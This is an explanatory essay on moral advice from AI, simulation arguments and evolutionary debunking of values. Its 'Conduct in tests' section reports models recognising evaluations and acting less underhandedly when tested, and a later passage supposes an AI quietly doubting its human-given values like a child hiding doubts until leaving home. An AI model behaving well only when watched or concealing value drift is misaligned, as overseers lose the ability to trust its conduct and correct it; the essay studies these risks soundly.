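On moral questions, researchers have mostly asked people to rate a machine's reasoning. In 2025 the psychologist Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from the model GPT-4o slightly above advice from The Ethicist, the New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had run a similar comparison with an older model, GPT-4, in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They gave a representative sample of 299 American adults moral evaluations written by people and by the model, without saying that any came from a machine. Participants rated the model's evaluations as better on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy they seemed. When then asked which evaluations a computer had written, participants guessed better than chance. The researchers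 suggest that participants may have recognized the model's evaluations by their quality.

These ratings are good evidence that many people would accept moral advice from a machine, but much weaker evidence that the advice is right. A reader may rate an answer highly because it agrees with what she already thought, or because it is calm, well organised and mentions everyone's feelings. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* notes that the polish and structure of a model's answers may affect how intelligent people think it is. Hackenburg's participants also felt they had learned a lot from false claims.

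Two experiments could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could ask a model to defend a verdict and then its opposite in equally good prose. If readers liked both essays about equally, they were probably rating the prose. Researchers could also have the model rewrite the human answers in its own style, without changing the reasoning, and see whether readers then rated them as highly as the model's answers.

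But even readers who ignored style would judge advice by their own moral views, as Americans in 1800 would have judged advice about interracial marriage. So if a superintelligence is wiser than people, its best advice might get worse ratings than GPT-4's, and it could get higher ratings by giving people advice they already agreed with.

### Conduct in tests

People could watch what a machine does instead of asking it for reasons, but AI models sometimes notice that they are being watched. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some models write in their reasoning, before acting, that they are probably in a test. They also found that models were less likely to do something underhand when they thought they were being tested.

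This makes good conduct weaker evidence of good values. Imagine that a machine with good values would pass 99% of tests, and that a machine with bad values would pass only 20% if it couldn't recognise them. Someone who began with an open mind could be almost certain that the machine was good after it had passed ten tests in a row. Now imagine that the bad machine recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. It would pass 92% of tests overall, and after ten passes the observer should be only about 68% confident that the machine is good. (Both figures treat the tests as independent.)

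### Whether models lean towards the same cosmic norms

Bostrom's cosmic host would be easier to believe in, and much easier to obey, if different superintelligences all discovered the same norms. One researcher is running an informal experiment to look for early signs of this in existing models.

He had several AI delegates with different philosophical outlooks amend a short set of principles clause by clause, and had another model merge their amendments. This produced one version for a 10% belief in the cosmic host and one for a 90% belief. Models from three developers then used each version to answer 30 dilemmas, many of which set the welfare of a few humans against something much larger. Some answers favoured human welfare, some the reduction of suffering, and some the cosmic host.

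OpenAI's GPT-5.1 generally chose to reduce suffering, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured humans. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest to influence, and chose the cosmic host's answer more often when its principles assumed that the host probably existed.

The models' disagreement counts slightly against the idea that capable minds arrive at the same norms independently. Since the models presumably learned from much of the same human writing, the disagreement probably comes from how each company trained them afterwards. Agreement wouldn't have shown much either, because models that learned from the same writing might agree without having discovered anything. Gemini's shifts in position are no evidence that it has found the host's wishes, since it was following the principles it had been given. AI models wrote the dilemmas, drawing on fiction and folklore, so a model may have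 responded partly to the kind of story it recognised.

The same researcher also paired copies of the same model and had them discuss the cosmic host for about 20 rounds. Two copies of an older model, Claude 3 Opus, drifted into expressions of bliss, then noticed and returned to analysis. Newer models didn't do this. Some models fairly objected that talk of a cosmic host could hide political questions about what humanity should want from a superintelligence.

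### The distance to a superintelligence

Khan's judges lacked a story that somebody could have given them at any time, whereas Conitzer's ants lack the concept of a farm, which nobody can give them. None of these experiments tested people on a question that depends on concepts they cannot grasp, and it is hard to see how one could, because the researchers would have to understand the question to write it.

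Evidence of failure therefore applies to a superintelligence better than evidence of success. If people can't tell true claims from false ones when today's models make them, they are unlikely to do so when a far more capable mind makes them. But people who can pick the right answer about a short story 88% of the time might still fail completely to judge a plan they had no concepts for.

But the failures may look worse than they are. Hackenburg's participants had about fifteen minutes and little reason to check anything. People deciding whether to trust a superintelligence could take months, consult specialists, and use software that had proved reliable on simpler tasks. Carro's results suggest that pooling many independent opinions would help too. How much these measures would help depends on how much more capable the AI is than its judges, and the experiments so far cover only small gaps.

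The experiments also provide very little evidence about values. Researchers can score a debate about supersonic aircraft because they already know what happened, but they have no agreed answer to the case of the unhappy hermit.

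## The argument that humans may be simulated

Humans may one day build a mind far more capable than their own, and such a mind might have built them. The best-known reason to take this seriously is Bostrom's simulation argument, which he drafted in 2001 and published in 2003. Bostrom starts from what a technologically mature civilisation could do with its computers and concludes that at least one of three claims is very probably true. The third is that almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated.

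### What the makers would need

In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom (2001) assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Philosophers call this substrate-independence, because the mind wouldn't depend on the particular material (the substrate) it runs on. Bostrom needs only a weak version of this assumption, which is that a computer would have experiences if it copied the workings of a human brain in fine detail, for example down to single neurons. He doesn't need to assume that a program would feel anything just because it passed for human in every conversation.

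The makers would also need a lot of computing power. One estimate, scaled up from a well-understood piece of nervous tissue in the retina, puts the whole brain at about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Another, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10⁴² operations a second, using only mechanisms already understood. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind, which he calls an ancestor-simulation, would take 10³² to 10³⁵ operations. Such a computer would finish in about a ten-millionth of a second.

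Bostrom's total looks too low. If 100 billion people live for 50 years each, simulating their minds at 10¹⁷ operations a second per mind would take more than 10³⁷ operations, or about 15 microseconds on the planetary computer. But he is right that errors of this size hardly matter, since the computer could still run more than 60,000 human histories every second.

These figures cover only brains, not the world around them. Bostrom agrees that nobody could simulate a whole universe down to its smallest particles unless someone discovers new physics. But the makers would only have to stop the people inside from noticing anything wrong. They could leave out the fine structure of the Earth's interior, simulate distant stars only roughly, and fill in the view through an electron microscope when somebody looked. Computers inside the simulation would need more care, because people can check their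 results. If somebody noticed a mistake, the makers could edit her memory, or go back a few seconds and run the simulation again.

### The formula

Suppose 10,000 civilisations reach roughly our level. One in a hundred reaches technological maturity, and one in a hundred of those runs ancestor-simulations, which leaves one civilisation running them. If it runs a million, there are a million simulated histories and 10,000 real ones, so about 99% of all histories are simulated. If it runs only 1,000, the simulated share is about 9%.

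In general, let f_P be the share of civilisations that reach maturity, f_I the share of those that run simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. For every real history there are then f_P·f_I·N simulated ones, and the simulated fraction is

f_sim = f_P·f_I·N / (f_P·f_I·N + 1)

If f_P and f_I are both 0.01, this gives about 0.99 (100/101) when N is 1,000,000 and about 0.09 (0.1/1.1) when N is 1,000.

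The formula counts histories, so it gives the right fraction of people who are simulated only if a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one. A million simulations of a village of 500 would contain 500 million people, far fewer than have lived on Earth.

Bostrom's estimates of computing power suggest that N could be enormous. If it were a trillion, the simulated fraction would be below 1% only if f_P times f_I were below about one in a hundred trillion. So unless almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated, either almost no civilisation reaches maturity or almost no mature civilisation runs ancestor-simulations. But the estimates cover only how many simulations mature civilisations could run, and they might choose to run far fewer. Someone who thinks that even the most interested civilisations would stop after a thousand can accept the formula and still think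 we are probably not simulated.

Bostrom thinks the most natural reading of the first alternative, that almost no civilisation reaches maturity, is that some dangerous invention destroys nearly every civilisation that develops it. But the alternative doesn't imply that humans will die out soon, because it could also be true if they stayed near their present level for a very long time or if their technology collapsed permanently.

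The second alternative requires advanced civilisations to be remarkably alike. They might all come to think it wrong to create people who would suffer, but they would also have to enforce a ban on everybody. Or they might all lose interest in running ancestor-simulations. If a mature civilisation has a billion members with the resources to run one, and each has a one in a hundred million chance of wanting to, then on average ten of them will want to. Bostrom concludes that if the second alternative is true, mature societies contain practically no rich individuals with humanlike desires who are free to act on them.

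New evidence could change how likely each alternative seems. If people found a hazard that wipes out nearly every advanced civilisation, the first alternative would become more likely and the other two less likely. If people began to run ancestor-simulations themselves, that would be strong evidence against the first two, and they would have to conclude that they were almost certainly simulated too.

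### From a fraction to a probability

Inferring that you are probably simulated from the fact that 99% of people like you are simulated requires a further premise, which Bostrom calls the Bland Indifference Principle. If a fraction x of all people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you have no information about which group you belong to, your confidence that you are simulated should be x. Similarly, if 99 of the 100 patients in a drug trial receive a placebo that tastes exactly like the drug, each patient should be 99% confident that she is taking the placebo.

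We may be the original humans, with all the simulated ones still to come. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, agrees that this is possible but asks how likely it is. To simulated people, it would also seem that nobody has built such a simulation yet. If everyone in that position concluded that they were the originals, almost everyone would be wrong.

The principle applies only to people with no other relevant evidence, and some people may have more evidence than others. In answer to the question "What if one is Elon Musk?", Bostrom suggests that makers might take a particular interest in famous people. Suppose there are eight billion real people, of whom 1,000 are world-famous. The makers run ten full copies of this world, plus a million simulations in which only one person, a famous one, is conscious. An ordinary person should then be about 91% confident that she is simulated,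 and a famous person 99.9%.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) points out that a realistic simulation would have to be an approximation, so a human mind could in theory contain enough information to show whether it was simulated. But people inside the simulation might lack the computing power to find that information, in which case the principle would still apply to them.

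One objection to simply counting minds is that each mind should count in proportion to the energy its computations use, and simulated minds might use very little. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, take this objection seriously but think the number of simulated minds could make up for their low energy use. If a simulated mind used a millionth of a brain's energy and so counted for a millionth as much, a billion simulated minds would still outweigh one real mind by a thousand to one.

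The argument shows at most that one of the three alternatives is true, so people can accept it while rejecting the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and usually declines to name a figure, though in 2001 he thought it reasonable to divide one's confidence roughly evenly among the three alternatives. He has noticed that many people find it obvious which alternative is true, but they pick different ones.

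Popular accounts often drop the first two alternatives. ScienceAlert's *Why Do Some People Think We Live in a Simulation?* describes humanity simulating the 21st century trillions of times, and infers that you are probably in one of the simulations. That follows if humanity will run them, but the first two alternatives are ways that might not happen. Even *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilisations, describes Bostrom as concluding that you are far more likely to be simulated than not. The review takes the hypothesis seriously enough to list possible signs of it, such as rounding errors in the laws of physics. The Skeptic's *Our universe is not just a computer simulation* (2026) mocks the hypothesis's rich admirers in the rest of its title, "but try telling that to the billionaires of Big Tech".

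### Makers who are not our descendants

Turchin and colleagues argue that we are more likely to be in a simulation made by aliens than in an ancestor-simulation, which a civilisation runs of its own past. A civilisation could simulate humans without having human ancestors, just as game designers create dragons that never existed. A civilisation that wondered why it had never met another might also simulate many possible civilisations to estimate how common each kind is.

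Turchin and colleagues reduce the alternatives to two: either we are simulated, or simulations are extremely rare in the universe, whoever or whatever creates them. Human extinction matters less in this version because others could simulate us after we had died out, or could have invented us while trying out different starting points for evolution, in which case there never was a real Earth. A moral ban among our descendants would also matter less, because every other kind of maker would have to abstain too for simulations to be rare. Turchin and colleagues admit that if our extinction were inevitable, it would suggest that other civilisations usually die out too.

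This is a smaller change than it seems, because Bostrom already defines f_P as a share of all human-level civilisations and sets our own chance of reaching maturity equal to it. He adds in his FAQ that if we are simulated, our "home" civilisation is by definition the one that built the computer running the simulation.

The wider argument also makes it harder to decide whom to count. Suppose alien makers invent a trillion species, including humans, and simulate each once. If there was also one real human history, half of all humans are simulated, however many other creatures the makers create. If there was no real human history, all humans are simulated. The other species would affect the calculation only if we counted their members as people we might have been. Bostrom says he concentrates on ancestor-simulations because the method is more solid there, and that it is less clear whether an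 indifference principle covers very different observers.

Counting people across the whole universe raises a further problem if the universe is infinite. It could then contain infinitely many real people and infinitely many simulated ones, so the ratio between them would be undefined. Bostrom suggests drawing a sphere around the computer's location in base reality, finding what share of the observers inside it are simulated, and seeing what that share approaches as the sphere grows. He argues that cosmologists need some measure like this anyway, since in a big enough universe every possible observation is made by someone.

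Turchin and colleagues also argue more generally that we should expect simulations to outnumber real worlds because imitations usually take fewer resources to make than originals. For example, most people have seen many nuclear explosions on film and none in person. But all of those films had real viewers. The example shows that people see more imitations than originals, but for the argument to work, most of the viewers would have to be imitations themselves.

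If the makers of a simulation need not be our descendants, they could be AI systems that simulate people for reasons no human would share. Turchin and colleagues expect that the period when human-level AI first appears will be among the most commonly simulated. If so, living in this century would be some evidence that we are simulated. But their expectation relies on guesses about what the makers would find interesting.

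### Why Kipping gives no more than even odds

The astronomer David Kipping thinks that people who say we are almost certainly simulated have forgotten that there may be no simulations. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), he combines Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that nobody ever creates simulated worlds with conscious people in them. He gives this hypothesis and its opposite a probability of one half each.

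If nobody creates simulated worlds, we are certainly not simulated. If somebody creates N of them alongside the one real world, the chance that ours is simulated is N/(N + 1). If these two cases are equally likely, the probability that we are simulated is half of N/(N + 1). This is 45% with nine simulated worlds and just under 50% with a million, and it can never reach 50%. Kipping thinks even this is too high, because the hypothesis that includes simulations is much more complicated.

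Kipping's limit of one half comes entirely from his starting odds. Someone who began 90% confident that simulated worlds exist would end up close to 90% confident of living in one, and someone who split their confidence evenly among Bostrom's three alternatives would end up at about a third. Kipping's calculation is therefore a much stronger objection to Elon Musk than to Bostrom, since Kipping quotes Musk as putting the chance that we live in base reality at one in billions.

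Some philosophers would object to a different step, Kipping's assumption that our existence is equally likely on both hypotheses. On a rival view, your existence is evidence for theories on which there are more people like you, just as drawing a winning ticket is evidence that the lottery printed many winners. If there would be a million simulated worlds on one hypothesis and none on the other, this rule would turn Kipping's even odds into odds of about a million to one in favor of the first. But the rule would also let an astronomer infer that the universe is heavily populated without making any observations, and many people find that hard to accept.

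Kipping also considers that humans haven't yet created any simulated worlds, and finds that this barely affects his result. Somewhat oddly, his model treats the people of base reality as having run simulations throughout their history, so if simulations exist at all, anyone who has not run one must be simulated. But the people of base reality had a time before their first simulation, and anyone who reasoned this way then would have been wrong. The mistake matters little when there are very many simulated worlds. Like Bostrom, Kipping holds that if humans started creating them, the probability that we are simulated would rise almost to one.

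### Whether a simulated mind would feel anything

If computers can't be conscious, nobody who has experiences is simulated. Mature civilisations could then be common, and run trillions of detailed simulations, without any of Bostrom's three alternatives being true. His argument therefore depends on substrate-independence, the idea that consciousness doesn't require a biological brain, which he assumes. Chalmers thinks this assumption is probably right, while Godfrey-Smith suspects that experience may need a biological brain. Researchers on both sides published new arguments in 2026.

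Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that a computer could really have the organisation needed for consciousness if consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and not on a particular chemistry. A simulated calculator, for example, really does add. Chalmers gave Godfrey-Smith much the same answer to the common objection that a simulated brain wouldn't make a computer conscious, just as a simulated hurricane doesn't make it windy.

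Kanai and Ma require much more of a computer than humanlike behaviour. An enormous table listing a person's response to every possible situation would behave exactly like her, but nothing inside it would work as her brain does. The computer's internal states would have to affect one another as the brain's do, including when something disturbs them. They would also have to be real divisions in how the machine works, not just labels a programmer puts on it. Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any system organised this way is conscious, including a simulated one. They don't claim that any existing computer has this organisation.

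They also discuss integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects within the hardware. Findlay and colleagues argued in 2024 that, according to this theory, an ordinary computer could reproduce everything another system does without having the same experiences. If they are right, makers with ordinary computers could fill a world with people who behave just like us but don't have experiences like ours. But the makers might be able to build hardware with the physical structure needed for those experiences.

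Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, reject substrate-independence. They imagine that a single plug can power either an AI that begs for its life or the incubator of a premature baby, and argue that people should unplug the AI. They hold that experience is fundamental, not produced by matter, and that a conscious subject always appears as a living body that sustains itself through its own metabolism, so an AI is at best a good mimic. Their argument concerns AI systems, but it would apply equally to a simulated human, whose metabolism would be part of the program.

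They are right that substrate-independence is a debatable assumption, not a scientific finding. But their own view depends partly on using "consciousness" to mean the state of being a living subject, which they say continues even in dreamless sleep. If a machine had feelings without being alive, they would want another word for those feelings. The simulation argument, however, requires only that a simulated life could feel like this one from the inside, whatever that is called.

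Experts are unlikely to agree soon about which systems can be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description at which each one locates it, from outward behaviour to a living body in its surroundings. It then estimates the chance that current language models are capable of consciousness, under different assumptions about which level matters and how to read the evidence. The illustrative results run from below 0.01 to about 0.8, and the paper warns against treating this as an established range. A detailed copy of a human brain would differ greatly from a language model, but the same disagreement about levels would apply to it.

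Someone who is unsure whether a computer could be conscious can include that doubt in her estimate of whether she is simulated. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that a computer could be conscious and, if it could, a one in three chance that she is simulated. Her confidence that she is simulated should then be 20%.

Turchin and colleagues consider a milder objection, that consciousness is possible in a computer but takes extra resources, so makers would usually leave it out. In that case, having experiences would be some evidence of being real. But if the makers simulated a million histories for every real one, and only one in a thousand of those included conscious people, there would still be a thousand conscious simulated histories for each real one. So the objection would show that we are probably real only if consciousness were extremely rare among simulations.

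### Limits from physics

Some physicists have looked for signs of the makers' computer. In 2014 Beane, Davoudi and Savage suggested that if the computer calculated space on a regular grid, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive more often from some directions than from others. Bostrom replies that human physicists already use improved grids that remove this effect, and that laying a uniform grid over the whole observable universe would waste a huge amount of computing power.

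Turchin and colleagues describe an experiment on the bit flips that radiation sometimes causes in computer memory. If radiation in the makers' world were causing these errors in our computers, moving a computer within our world shouldn't change how often they occur. The experimenter put a computer in a shielded underground bunker, and the error rate fell sharply, so radiation in our own world causes at least most of the errors. But makers who could simulate human minds could presumably protect their own memory chips, so the result is little evidence about whether they exist.

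Other physicists have argued that the calculations would be too hard. Ringel and Kovrizhin showed in 2017 that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some newspapers reported this as proof that we are not simulated. Bostrom answers that the makers could use quantum computers or fake what our instruments read. Vazza argued from astrophysics in 2025 that it is nearly impossible for us to be living in a simulation. Bostrom similarly replies that Vazza assumes the makers would simulate everything in full. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that no computer inside a universe could simulate that universe, because the simulation would contain people running simulations of their own, without end. But our makers would be outside our universe, and Bostrom thinks they could stop us before we used too much of their computing power.

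The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has objected that the laws of nature look the same to observers moving at different steady speeds, and that a simulation built on a grid of bits wouldn't reproduce this. A commenter on Aaronson's blog post *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation* suggests that the makers' computers might not use bits, but adds that this seems to make the hypothesis untestable.

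Kipping's general reply to objections from physics is that if we are simulated, everything we know about physics is knowledge of the simulation, and the makers' universe could have very different laws. This protects the simulation hypothesis but helps Bostrom less, because he used our physics to estimate how many simulations a mature civilisation could run. Critics could therefore say that his argument undermines itself.

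### The claim from undecidability

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, claim that logic rules out the simulation hypothesis. They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. As *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) states it, any consistent formal system that can express arithmetic, and whose theorems an algorithm could list, has some true statements that cannot be proved within it.

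Faizal and colleagues argue that a complete theory of physics would be a system of this kind, so some truths about the universe would have no proof in it. They suggest that the exact inner state of a black hole might be one such truth. To cover these truths, they add a "truth predicate" to the theory, a label that picks out true statements but that no algorithm could compute. They hold that something in nature corresponds to this label. Any simulation would have to run an algorithm and would miss it, so they conclude that our universe is "definitely not a simulation".

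Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can run a process without being able to prove everything about it. His example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of squares. A live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, but any laptop can run the game because it only has to work out one step at a time.

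Redden's paper is a short independent preprint, but its point seems correct. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Universe can't be a simulation?* made the same point with the same example in November 2025. The point also applies to cases that Faizal and colleagues use. For example, they note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system of many particles will eventually reach thermal equilibrium. That is a question about the distant future, like whether a pattern in the Game of Life will settle down, and makers who calculated one moment after another would never have to answer it. Redden says that Faizal and colleagues would need to show that nature has to solve an undecidable problem to get from one moment to the next, and nobody has evidence that it does.

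Faizal and colleagues also appeal to an argument by John Lucas and Roger Penrose that human understanding goes beyond computation. As *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains it, no consistent formal system of this kind can prove its own consistency, but people can often see that it is consistent, so they seem to know something the system can't prove. This argument is far from generally accepted, partly because people can be wrong about consistency. The logician Gottlob Frege saw nothing wrong with his own system until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

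Even if nature contains something that no algorithm can reproduce, someone could still have made us. Makers who faked most of the universe could leave that part out, as long as human minds didn't depend on it. If human minds do depend on it, as Penrose believes, physical processes in the brain make use of it. Makers with similar processes in their own world might use them to build a machine that simulates people, which would be more powerful than the computers we know.

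## Whether being made by others would discredit our moral beliefs

Makers who could simulate people could presumably choose what those people thought was right and wrong. If somebody chose our moral beliefs, it seems we should trust those beliefs less, but how much less depends on how much we should have trusted them otherwise. Some philosophers think that evolution alone is enough to discredit our moral beliefs, even if nobody made us.

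### The pill and the boat

In his 2006 book *The Evolution of Morality*, the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that causes this belief. The discovery isn't evidence that Napoleon won, but if the pill is your only source, you no longer have any reason to think he lost. Joyce thinks natural selection gave us our moral beliefs in a similar way. People who felt bound by duties cooperated better and left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not they really had any duties.

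Street (2006) makes a similar argument against moral realists in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Almost everywhere, people believe that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that someone who has helped them deserves help in return. Creatures who believed the opposite would have neglected their young and attacked their friends, and so left few descendants. If we had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel that they ought to kill another man's children, and the mothers might not blame them.

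Street asks realists how this history is related to the moral truths they believe in. If they say the two are unrelated, then trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. It might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, because it could end up in so many other places.

Moral realists may say that people can correct their values by reasoning about them. Street accepts that reasoning has changed human values a great deal, but she argues that people can only test a moral belief against ordinary facts and their other moral beliefs. If most of those moral beliefs are mistaken, reasoning with them won't help much. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

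Realists could say instead that natural selection favoured ancestors who noticed moral truths, just as it favoured ancestors who noticed cliffs. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. People who judged that they should return favours did return them, which helped them survive and have children, much as snapping shut on insects helps a Venus flytrap. This explanation of why we make the judgement doesn't depend on whether it is true, whereas any explanation of why believing in a cliff helped our ancestors has to include the cliff.

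Street admits that she relies on speculation about how minds evolved, and *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions whether her hypotheses and Joyce's are credible. In *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, Koon (2021) thinks the argument can survive much of this doubt. Even if selection gave us no special moral faculty, it would be enough that selection disposed us to assume, regardless of the truth, that other people's lives matter and that we should sometimes act against our own interests. Nearly every moral theory depends on both assumptions.

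### Debunking some values or all of them

Joyce and Street argue that if realism is true, evolution discredits all our moral beliefs. Other philosophers use evolution more selectively. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that it discredits the belief that we should put our own interests first, but not the belief that everyone's good matters equally. François Jaquet uses it against our favouritism towards our own species. If a selective argument succeeds, people can still use their other moral beliefs to correct the discredited ones. They couldn't do this if every moral belief were discredited, which is one reason to doubt the argument against all of them rather than the beliefs themselves.

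Dale and Saad (2024) point out in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that this matters to anyone choosing values for an AI. Suppose an engineer is about to give a powerful system her own values when she finds what looks like strong evidence that evolution has distorted them. Even if the evidence is misleading and her values are fine, it seems wrong for her to carry on as planned. She might instead tell the system to follow whatever moral theory is true. But her belief that an AI ought to follow the true theory is also a value judgement, so an argument that discredited all value judgements would discredit it too.

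The system might also apply the argument to itself, asking about humans what we would ask about our own makers. It would know that humans had chosen its first values, that natural selection had shaped those humans, and that humans often try to influence others' values without caring whether those values are true. Dale and Saad compare the system to a child with a strict religious upbringing who keeps her doubts to herself until she leaves home.

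They think it safer for an AI to change its values too little in response to such arguments than too much, because people could correct the first mistake later. They suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. For example, three copies of GPT-4 might play a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results) and a defender of common-sense morality. Testers would show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad is only a product of evolution, then have them vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly bigger budget. One vote against would be enough to block the killing.

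An argument could do harm only if it convinced all three members. But copies of one model may have the same weaknesses whatever roles they play. A parliament of different models would probably be safer, just as mixed panels of judges did better in Carro's experiments.

### Putting makers in evolution's place

Koon uses a story about a designed machine to explain why the history of a belief matters. A physicist hands Pete a black box with headphones and tells him that it detects morphic resonance fields, which Pete has never heard of. The box clicks now and then, and Pete believes him. Later he calls a number stamped on the box and learns that the manufacturer built it as a metronome and threw it out because it couldn't keep time. Pete should stop believing that the box detects morphic resonance, even though he still doesn't know what morphic resonance is.

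Koon reasons that things made for one task are useless for most others. A heart can pump blood, but it can't do arithmetic. This is true whether natural selection or a designer gave the thing its task. So if we had makers, we would want to know what they meant our moral sense to do.

Perhaps they didn't design it at all and simply copied values that had already evolved. Makers who scanned human brains would have done this. Makers who chose some physical laws and left the program running overnight, as Chalmers imagines, would have had much the same effect, because our values would have evolved inside the simulation. An exact copy of a timetable has the same mistakes as the original and no new ones. Someone who trusts evolved values should trust exact copies of them equally, and someone who doesn't has no additional reason for doubt. (Makers who ran a million worlds and kept only the ones whose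 people had convenient values would have been choosing those values after all.)

Makers might instead have set our values to serve a purpose of their own. They might have wanted people who worked hard, had children and never asked to be let out, and so made us admire work, family and patience. Under Koon's principle, we should then distrust our moral sense, as we already should if we evolved. But people who trust evolved values would have new reason for doubt. They usually think that creatures tend to value what helps them survive, and that surviving and doing well are good for those creatures. Makers needn't have kept this connection between what we value and what is good for us. For example, a farmer who breeds cows to walk calmly into the slaughterhouse has given them an attitude that benefits the farmer, not the cows.

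The other new reason is that makers can plan ahead. An unplanned process can distort our values, but it can't deliberately interfere with our ability to correct them. Makers who expected us to reason about our values could have made arguments against the values they favoured feel weak, or made us lose interest whenever we came close to the truth.

A third possibility is that the makers knew moral truths and built us to recognise them. Our moral sense would then have been made for the task realists want it to do, and the evolutionary challenge would no longer apply to us, though it might apply to the makers. If they had evolved, Street could ask how they came to know moral truths, and if they had been made, she could ask the same about their own makers. We also couldn't tell that we had such makers from the fact that our moral beliefs seemed right to us, because those beliefs would seem right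 whichever kind of makers we had.

### How far confidence should fall

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each moral question has ten possible answers, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Suppose also that we get 60% right if we simply evolved, 20% if makers set our values for a purpose of their own, and 90% if they built us to recognise moral truths.

Now suppose we learn that we are simulated. We think there is a 0.7 chance that our makers copied evolved values, a 0.2 chance that they set our values for their own purposes, and a 0.1 chance that they built us to recognise moral truths. The share of moral questions we should expect to get right is

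0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.42 + 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.55

This is only slightly worse than 60%, because copying is the most likely case and doesn't affect accuracy, and makers who knew the truth partly offset makers who had other aims. Someone who thought there was only a one in three chance of being simulated should expect about 58% of their moral beliefs to be right.

The share of moral questions we should expect to get right drops a lot only if there is a much higher chance that makers set our values for their own purposes. If that chance were 0.6, with 0.3 for copying and still 0.1 for makers who built us to recognise the truth, we should expect to get 39% right. Assuming that makers with their own purposes distorted our values more thoroughly would make less difference. With the original chances, we would still expect to get 51% right even if people with such makers got every moral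 question wrong.

The drop wouldn't affect every moral belief equally. Makers who wanted obedient workers might have given us false ideas about duty but left our views about honesty between friends alone. We know roughly what evolution rewarded, so we can be suspicious when our principles happen to favour our relatives. But unless we found signs of our makers' purpose in the world, we wouldn't know what they wanted or which beliefs to suspect.

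Street wouldn't let a realist assume the 60% figure. If realism is true and evolution has nothing to do with moral truth, evolved creatures might do no better than guessing, which would get 10% right. Suppose the same is true of creatures whose makers set their values for a purpose. Then learning that we were simulated should raise the share we expect to get right from 10% to 18%, because there would be a small chance that somebody had meant us to see the truth.

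This would be odd comfort, and it probably wouldn't last. Someone persuaded by Street would doubt that evolved makers could know moral truths, and might lower the chance that we have makers who do from 0.1 to 0.01. The expected share would then be about 11%. So the simulation hypothesis threatens moral beliefs most for people who trust evolution and distrust makers, because it can hardly make things worse if evolution has already discredited those beliefs.

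### If moral truths depend on what we value

Constructivists can avoid most of this. They hold that moral truths follow from the attitudes of those who value things, so our values can't fail to match some separate set of truths. Nobody thinks British table manners are mistaken because they have a history, or because a different history would have produced different manners. Similarly, if makers gave parents their love for their children, that love is still the parents' own and still gives them reasons to feed and protect their children. Street uses her dilemma to argue for a view of this kind.

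Origins may still matter to people who care about them. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would give up this belief after learning all the facts, including how it evolved, and thinking carefully, many constructivists would say that it is false. A person might likewise admire obedience until she learned that her makers had given her this attitude to save themselves trouble. If she would then stop admiring it, she was wrong about it by her own standards. Someone else might learn the same thing and still admire obedience.

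Constructivism also has a strange consequence if makers can change people. Suppose they edited every parent overnight so that none of them cared about their children, even after long reflection. A realist would say that the parents still ought to feed their children in the morning, even though they could no longer see it. A constructivist who follows Hume would have to say that they no longer had any reason to, unless something else they valued gave them one. A Kantian constructivist could avoid this by showing that anyone who values anything must care about children, but the argument would have to work even on the edited parents. So if constructivism is true, our makers' influence doesn't discredit our moral beliefs, because the makers in effect decide what is true.

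### Whether realists may use their moral beliefs

Many realists answer Street by explaining how evolution could have led us to moral truths without our ancestors noticing them. Natural selection led people to think that surviving and doing well are good. If these things really are good, then many of our moral beliefs are true, and this is no coincidence. Philosophers call this a third-factor explanation because a third thing, such as well-being, explains both why we hold the beliefs and why they are true.

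The explanation would still work if makers had copied our values. It would work less well if they had chosen our values for a purpose, because it would then require that purpose to depend on our doing well. For example, makers studying healthy societies might have given us good values, but makers studying wars would have had no reason to.

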